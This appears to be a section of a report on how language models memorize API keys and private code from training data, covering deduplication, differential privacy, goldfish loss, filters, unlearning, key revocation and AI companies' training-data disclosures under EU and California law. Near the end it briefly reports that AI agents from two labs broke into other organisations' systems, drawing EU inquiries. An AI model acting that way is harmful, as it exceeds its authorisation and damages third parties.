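Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so developers remove it before training. Software usually finds near-copies by reducing each text to a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the text does. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes the cleaning of a collection of scanned books, in which software gives each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint based on short overlapping pieces of its text. Two paragraphs count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most five bits. The collection has about 1.4 billion paragraphs, too many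 to compare every pair, so the software compares only paragraphs whose fingerprints share an identical section.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without its repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, about 95% fewer.

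Deduplication has few drawbacks. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made training faster and left the model just as good at predicting text. Deduplication helps less if developers train on the same data repeatedly, because doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a model reproduced a passage.

The result is weaker evidence for keys than for longer text, because the deduplication method removed only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, and many keys are shorter than that. If fifty developers paste the same key into otherwise different programs, software that compares whole files will keep all fifty. The WalkScore key that appeared on 1,871 subdomains could survive in the same way. Software could search for the key itself, but it would first have to recognise it, which the filters failed to do.

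Kandpal and colleagues also studied ordinary web text and left open whether repetition explains leaks from source code to the same extent.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one piece:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

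M is the training procedure, which involves chance, and S is any set of outcomes, such as those in which somebody gets Ana's key out of the model. When the formula holds, including the piece can raise the probability of S to at most e^ε times what it would be without the piece, plus a small allowance, δ. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give stronger protection.

To meet this definition, developers change how the model learns. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* explains the usual method. For each training example, the software calculates how the example would change the model's weights and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then averages the changes from many examples and adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any one example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

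Google used this method for all of the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model that never trained on Ana's random key would have almost no chance of producing it, so the first term on the right of the formula is close to zero and the limit is about δ. If the key was in only one piece of the training data, the chance that anyone could extract it is at most about one in 9 billion, even with a very large number of prompts.

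### What counts as one piece

The guarantee depends on what the developers count as one piece of training data. For VaultGemma, a piece is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones together. If a document appears more than once in the training data, each copy counts separately. Google's mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

A key that appears in several sequences therefore gets weaker protection. Under the standard rule for combining sequences, ten with the same key raise the maximum chance of extraction from one in 9 billion to about one in 120. At thirteen, the calculated maximum is above 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. These are worst-case limits, and the real risk may be much lower, but the weaker guarantee explains why Kandpal and colleagues say that developers who use differential privacy still need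 to remove duplicates.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement of the model that when developers know which user each piece of data came from, it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a single unit. This would suit records from coding assistants. If Ana's key appeared in fifty of her requests, the guarantee would cover all fifty together, though it would still be weaker if her colleagues had sent the key too.

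### How VaultGemma performs

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorization, even when it counted near matches. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorized some text.

The protection made the model considerably less capable. The table shows its scores on four standard tests alongside those of its unprotected counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, and those of GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

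| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. Private training also needs very large batches of examples to average out the noise. Each update to VaultGemma's weights used about 518,000 sequences.

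VaultGemma also makes more factual mistakes than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check their claims against Wikipedia. For articles about AI, Wikipedia supported 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims and 51.9% of Gemma 3's. For science, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on science, although the Wikipedia articles were written after its release.

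In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to keep ε at 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. So noise may keep a model from learning a repeated secret even where the formula provides no guarantee. But the test used only five facts for each level of repetition, and VaultGemma's much larger batches make it easier to learn from repeated text. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many sequences.

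### Differential privacy in fine-tuning

Adding noise during training may reduce performance less when a company fine-tunes an existing model on its own code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tested this with six code models and 1,346 Python files. At the weakest of three privacy settings (ε = 10), memorization fell by about 70% for licence texts and almost 100% for import statements, the lines that load other software. It fell by only about 20% for control flow, the code that determines which steps run and in what order. The models did about as well on programming tests as models fine-tuned without noise, although a comparison of six models could miss a moderate drop in performance.

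The study measured ordinary code rather than keys, and it protected each snippet separately, so a key that appears in many snippets would again have a weaker guarantee. The *VaultGemma* report points out that differentially private fine-tuning doesn't remove anything the model memorized in pretraining.

### Training that skips some tokens

A less demanding method is to give the model the whole text during training but not train it to predict every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of this called goldfish loss. Training normally corrects the model's prediction of every token. Goldfish loss skips a fraction of them, such as one in four, so the model has to guess those tokens if it later starts to reproduce the passage. A wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

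The method has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would eventually learn them all. The software therefore decides whether to skip a token by doing a calculation on the tokens just before it, which gives the same result whenever the text is the same.

In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with normal training and none with goldfish loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method also cut exact recall in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they hadn't been trained on in the experiment.

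Models trained this way do about as well on standard tests but need more training text. Hans and colleagues skipped one token in four and needed 26.7 billion tokens to match normal training on 20 billion. They warn that the method offers no guarantee, and that outsiders can often still work out whether a passage was in the training data.

Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, used goldfish loss in pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. The developers tested this by planting passages from old books in the data up to 128 times each. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models' continuations of these passages were on average no closer to the original text than their continuations of passages from books that the developers hadn't planted. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters trained without goldfish loss reproduced most such passages almost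 perfectly after 128 repeats.

Apertus still closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with different line breaks and spacing. Whether training skipped a token depended on the 50 tokens before it, so a single extra line break could change which tokens were skipped. The model could then learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

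If a key appears in many different files, the model may still learn the whole key from the files together, because the text before the key varies and training skips different parts of the key each time.

The method can also miss short strings entirely. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* describes experiments that skipped only 2% of tokens. At that rate, there is about a two in three chance that none of the tokens in a 20-token key are skipped. But if training does skip a few tokens of a random key, the key is better protected than ordinary prose, because the model has no pattern from which to guess the missing tokens.

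Supervised fine-tuning already avoids training the model to predict any of the user's input, but it is less clear whether this prevents leaks. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) looked for names that appeared only in the input. In one test on hospital records, a small Llama model gave 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these were repeats of 15 different names each time. Some larger models gave fewer correct names after fine-tuning.

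### Blocking secrets in the output

A company that runs a model can check each answer before the user sees it. One kind of filter looks for strings in the format of a key. It can't distinguish a memorized key from an invented one, but it can block both, since a user rarely needs either. It will sometimes hide a harmless sample key, and it misses the same kinds of secrets that scanners of training data miss.

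Another kind compares the answer with the training data. The data is too large to search in full each time, so the company can store compact fingerprints of its passages and search those instead. Hans and colleagues note that this can miss text that differs slightly from the original. Such misses matter more for private code than for keys, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work.

The best evidence on keys comes from Huang and colleagues' tests of two filters that block output matching public code. Copilot's filter helped, but CodeWhisperer's barely did. Neither was designed specifically to catch secrets, so a dedicated filter might do better.

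Output filters do not change the model, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the company's filter. The filters therefore protect secrets only in models that the company keeps on its own servers.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model to stop it producing particular information. Szep and colleagues tested one called UnDial, which lowers the probability the model gives to the tokens of a private name while keeping its other predictions much the same. They also tried preference training, which teaches the model to favour a name-masked version of a text over the original.

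Both methods reduced leaks more consistently than differential privacy and were quicker and easier to train. Differential privacy did best in some tests. On hospital discharge summaries, it cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, but its results varied a lot between training runs. Combining it with preference training didn't give the advantages of both.

The researchers trained the models to suppress one set of names and then measured leaks of other names. This tests whether a model has become less likely to reveal names in general, but it doesn't show that the model forgot any particular name. Someone who wants a company to remove one key needs evidence about that key.

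A model may still have stored a key that it no longer outputs. A better test would also measure the key's exposure and repeat the measurement with different information in the prompt, as Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend for canaries. A key that seems to be gone could also come back after further training, which is called assisted memorization.

Retraining the model from scratch would remove the key if no copies remained in the training data. But training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million hours on graphics chips, so a company is unlikely to retrain a model of that size to remove one key. Retraining also wouldn't change copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. Hans and colleagues argue that developers should prevent memorization during training and use unlearning only for small corrections at the end.

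### Cancelling the secret

Revoking a leaked key works even if a model has stored it, and nobody has to find or delete the copies, because the issuing service decides whether a key is valid. Once Ana cancels her payment key, the service refuses every request that uses it, whether the sender found the key in a model's output, an old dataset or a stolen session log.

Many owners never revoke their leaked secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found to be valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. If secrets keep failing at that rate, about half of those that worked in 2026 will still work in 2033. These figures cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test automatically, which excludes most passwords.

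Newer secrets are more likely to work. GitGuardian reports that 77% of the leaked secrets it found in 2025 still work. Comparing the years suggests that owners who cancel a leaked secret mostly do so early, and the rest tend to leave it active for years.

GitGuardian attributes this to companies' fear of breaking their own systems. If Ana cancels her key before she has replaced it everywhere, her shop can't take payments. She can avoid this by creating a second key, switching every program to it and then cancelling the old one, but she has to know everywhere she used the old key. Keys that expire on their own reduce the problem, because a token that lasts an hour will be useless long before a model trained on it comes out.

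Some services cancel leaked keys without waiting for the owner. GitHub searches public repositories for keys from participating services and reports each one to the service that issued it, which can cancel the key or warn its owner. GitHub automatically cancels its own access tokens when they appear in a public repository. Canceling a key without warning may interrupt a customer's business, so many services prefer to send an alert.

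Scanning works only for recognisable keys in places the scanner can access. It doesn't help with a key in a private prompt or an uploaded workspace. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. The owner has to notice those leaks or replace keys regularly.

Cancelling a key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. A thief who used it to copy a customer database still has the copy. Similarly, after a private encryption key is replaced, anyone with the old key may still be able to read older messages they have copies of.

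### Private code has no off switch

Private code can't be revoked, because its value doesn't depend on a service accepting it. If a model reveals the discount rule in Ana's web shop, a competitor can use it immediately. Ana can change the rule, but the competitor will still know how she used to set her prices.

The other protections are also less effective for code. Goldfish loss makes it harder for a model to repeat a long file word for word, but the model still learns from most of the file and might write a program that behaves the same way. Private code has no distinctive format that an output filter could match. Differential privacy for single sequences protects each sequence separately, so the guarantee weakens when the same business logic appears in many files and old versions. Model developers could instead protect each repository as a unit, but they would have to limit the influence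 of far more text at once, which would probably reduce accuracy more.

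## What do labs and vendors say about where their data comes from, and can it be checked?

Most large AI companies now publish a summary of their training data. These summaries list broad kinds of sources, so they can't show whether a particular key or private file was included. Outsiders can check this only when an AI developer publishes the data.

### What a full record would hold

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, what terms it was obtained under, and what was done to it before training. The table shows invented provenance records for two copies of Ana's test script. A crawler took one from her public repository, and a coding assistant sent the other to its provider.

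| Entry | Crawler's copy | Assistant's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Ana's public repository, first commit | A request from Ana's editor |
| Date | Monday | Friday |
| Licence or consent | No licence found | Terms of service in force on Friday |
| User's setting at the time | None applies | Training allowed |
| Filters applied | Secret detector replaced one key | Secret detector found nothing |
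| Models trained on it | Model A | Models A and B |

The detector missed the key in the assistant's copy. If the company discovers this a year later, it can see from the last row that both models may have memorized the key. The company also has to save Ana's setting with each session. If it stores only her current setting and she changes it, nobody can check whether she allowed training on the day she sent the key.

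Detailed records of where data came from can conflict with privacy. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company automatically separates chats and coding sessions from the user's ID before using them. This protects the user if an employee reads the session, but it can make the session harder to find if the user asks about it. It also doesn't remove API keys from the text.

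### What the companies say

Most of the statements below come from summaries that the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies fill in a standard form, so their answers are fairly easy to compare.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest in general terms such as "reference materials" and "source code". It dates OpenAI's own crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so either the date is wrong or some of the data came from other people's crawlers.

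The form has separate questions about users' interactions with the model itself and with the company's other products. OpenAI answers no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The first answer is probably no because nobody outside the company had used Astra before its release. Someone who read only that answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

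For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Common Crawl and specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. Anthropic may also train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback, and on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers at least eight Gemini models. It mentions software code and chats with Gemini Apps but doesn't name any public datasets.

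SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) leaves out facts that Cursor had already published. The summary, updated in August to cover Grok 4.6, says that the extra training for Grok 4.6 included "anonymized Cursor workflow data". It mentions no Cursor data for Grok 4.5, although Cursor had announced that the model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. SpaceXAI may have included those tokens under a general phrase such as "content produced by third parties". The summary also omits the snapshot of Cursor's own code that entered training by accident, and its section on user data names only Grok.

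SpaceXAI doesn't explain how the Cursor data was anonymized. Removing the user's name from a session would leave any API key in the code, and private code can show which company it belongs to.

Microsoft makes the strongest claim about where its training data comes from. Its *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) says that this coding model for individual Copilot users was trained on "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data", presumably meaning that Microsoft can trace it. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) says that the model's successor builds on a general model called MAI-Thinking-1. The *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* says that Microsoft filtered out sensitive data and didn't use interaction data "from the model itself". That wording doesn't rule out data from other products, and it covers only the general model, not the coding models built on it.

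GitHub's promise not to train on stored private repositories doesn't cover what individual users send through Copilot. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* says that Meta, in its EU disclosure for the Muse Spark model, reports using every kind of source listed on the form, including user data.

In its documentation for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says it uses public and licensed data for pretraining and removes personal information "as much as possible". It may base a small part of its later training data on user input, after de-identifying it. It also says it tests the data before training, but gives no results.

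| Company and subject | Date | Code or user data named | What it says about personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | Source code; ChatGPT and Codex interactions | Filters "reduce" it |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | Software code; chats and coding sessions | No filter described |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July 2026 | Software code; Gemini Apps chats | No filter described |
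| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Source code; Grok interactions; Cursor data | Filters "reduce" it; Cursor data "anonymized" |
| Cursor, Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Users' and agents' work with codebases | No filter described |
| DeepSeek, V4 | April 2026 | Public and licensed data; some user input | Removes it "as much as possible"; de-identifies user input |

None of the six documents in the table mentions removing API keys or passwords from training data, and none gives an error rate for a filter. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use the same phrase, "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", which would fit a filter that removed only one name in a thousand. BigCode, by contrast, published test results for its detector.

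The companies may still filter out secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) mentions filtering training text as a possible use of Privacy Filter, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the tool on Astra's data.

### How the summaries compare

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab search for these summaries and grade them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that it had found 80 by December, and lists another 46 models that seem to be missing one. The list includes Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced two keys from public code in the test of deployed systems. The lab calls the list preliminary, and a summary for one model can sometimes cover others based on it.

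The lab gives one grade for transparency and one for usefulness, which includes how easily people can find and understand a summary. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. Apertus, the open Swiss model, got an A and an A+.

Two of the AI Accountability Lab's complaints matter especially for secrets. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. If they named the version, anyone could scan it for live keys, as Truffle Security did with the December 2024 archive. The lab also found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them.

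Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that companies still tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained.

### Open data and tracing tools

Much stronger checks are possible when developers train on public datasets, because anyone can download the data, run a secret scanner on it and compare the result with the developer's claims. Maynard shows that the developers of Apertus and of SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, both use public datasets and report using no user data.

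Tracing tools can make it easier to check what is in training data. BigCode's "Am I in The Stack" lets developers see which of a GitHub account's repositories are in the dataset by entering the username. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with a model's answer.

A match on a long random key would be strong evidence of memorization, but a match on a common phrase would not. The tool would also miss private code that a model had reworded.

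Truffle Security could count the live secrets in the Allen Institute's Dolma datasets because they are public, but thieves can search the data too. Developers therefore need to remove secrets before they publish. If they miss any, they can report them to the services that issued them.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

How much a claim is worth depends partly on who could find out if it were false.

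| Claim | Who can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A public dataset contains no live keys | Anyone who scans it | Keys that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| A tool doesn't upload whole repositories | Anyone who records its network traffic | Later versions and other settings |
| A company kept opted-out sessions out of training | An auditor with access to sessions, settings and training records | Whether the records are complete |
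| Nobody copied private code before the company deleted it | Nobody can fully check | Copies that left no record |

Cereblab exposed the Grok Build uploads by recording network traffic, but such recordings can't reveal what a company does with data after it arrives. An auditor could check SpaceXAI's claim about anonymized Cursor data by searching a random sample of the sessions for names, keys and company details. SpaceXAI could then publish the share of sampled sessions that still contained such details as an error rate, without revealing any session.

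The EU summaries aren't audited that way. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that companies fill in every answer themselves and nobody outside confirms it. Companies also report on the form whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it, so a developer that trained on a thousand coding sessions would tick the same box as one that trained on a billion.

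### Why deletion is hard to prove

A company can show an auditor that a folder is empty, but the same files may still be in backups, in datasets made from them, or on a contractor's servers. Deletion logs can show that someone ran the right command, but not that the company identified every copy.

Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) reports that one developer found records of ten ZCode uploads that Z.ai's server had confirmed. The records are evidence that Z.ai received the data, but only Z.ai could provide evidence that it had deleted the data. The outside checks that The Next Web reported don't settle whether the data was deleted, because they came later and looked only at what was left.

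Encryption can make deletion more reliable. If a company stores data only in encrypted form and then destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. Z.ai could have done this with ZCode by destroying the private key that decrypted the packages. But Z.ai had to decrypt the code to write documentation from it, so users would still have to trust that nobody had saved the decrypted code or copied the key.

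Even a proven deletion covers only the stored text, not anything that a model has already memorized from it.

### What happens after an opt-out?

Opting out normally doesn't change existing models, and the old data can also affect future ones. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says the company may reuse training material for newer versions of its models. How long Anthropic keeps personal data depends partly on how long the models trained on it remain in service and how long the company needs the data to investigate a model's behaviour.

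That last reason has some merit. If Claude produced a working key next year, Anthropic would need the old training data to find out whether the model had memorized it and from where. Deleting the data immediately would protect it from theft but make that investigation much harder. A company could reduce this tradeoff by deleting the text but keeping a fingerprint of each file and its provenance record. It could then check whether a known file was in the training data, but it couldn't search for a key without already having the file that contained it.

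### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required companies to publish summaries of the training content for newly released general-purpose models. They have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, published the form for the summaries in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline".

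The form has three parts. The first covers the company, the model and the rough amount of data, which for text is given as one of only three size bands. The top band covers every model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, so SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these broad ranges instead of precise figures.

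The second part covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content. It has no question about secrets, which helps explain why companies don't mention them. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI left the optional space for other information about data processing blank.

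A completed form would therefore be unlikely to reveal that a company had trained on private code. If xAI had trained on the repositories that Grok Build uploaded, it could have reported them as user data. SpaceXAI already answers yes to the question about user data because it trains on conversations with Grok, so using the repositories would not have changed its answer.

### California's law and privacy law

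California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish high-level summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. In some ways it requires more than the EU form. Developers have to say whether their datasets include personal information and describe any cleaning or processing. But a developer could describe its cleaning in general terms without saying whether it removed secrets, and the law doesn't require developers to publish the data or list individual files.

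xAI sued to block the law. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. remio, a software company's website, reports that a federal court upheld the law against xAI's objections. It is unclear from that account whether the court settled the constitutional questions or only refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

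Privacy laws give individuals stronger rights, but only over personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for a copy of their data, request deletion and object to some uses. Ana's payment key might count as personal data if it is tied to her own account. A company's pricing rules usually wouldn't count, and the company has no rights under the GDPR. It would have to rely on its contract, or on copyright or trade secret law.

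Some companies rely on consent to use personal data, and people can withdraw that consent at any time. Withdrawing it doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, so it doesn't by itself require a company to retrain a model. Other companies rely on legitimate interest, as GitHub does for Copilot in Europe, and people who want to stop that use have to object to it.

Anthropic says it answers GDPR requests within a month, or up to three months if they are complex. It warns that rights under the GDPR are limited and that it may not always be able to correct what a model says about someone. Anthropic might need Ana to send her key in order to find it, so she should cancel the key first.

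### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission could therefore demand the records behind an answer, for example, which readers of a summary can't do.

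The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side. The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, which could matter for private code because an employee may be the only person who both knows about a mistake in the training data and is willing to report it.

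The best-known requests concern a different problem, AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions after their agents did this. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

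The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is also looking into the training summaries. None of these accounts describes a fine over a summary.

### Why companies disclose so little

Companies have an interest in keeping some of this information secret, because choosing and mixing training data takes a lot of work and a competitor could copy a good recipe. This is a much stronger reason to withhold exact proportions or the contents of a licensed dataset than to withhold whether a filter looks for API keys or how many it missed in a test. A company could show commercially valuable details to an auditor or regulator in confidence.

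Disclosure could also help attackers. If a company listed every site it crawled, attackers could search those sites for leaked keys or plant harmful text for the next crawl. But Common Crawl's archives are already public, so naming the version a company used would give attackers little new information. Companies shouldn't publish private sessions, but an auditor could inspect a sample without taking a copy.

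Cost is the other common objection. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* answers that open-source developers already disclose more with far less money than the largest companies. That is a good answer for the EU form, which is only six pages, but it is less convincing for a full provenance record. The developers of models such as SmolLM3 and Apertus don't train on private sessions, so they don't have to track millions of users' settings.

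Keeping such a record is much cheaper if a company starts when it collects the data, because software can automatically attach the date, source and user's setting to each session. If the company didn't save the setting at the time, it may be unable to reconstruct it later.
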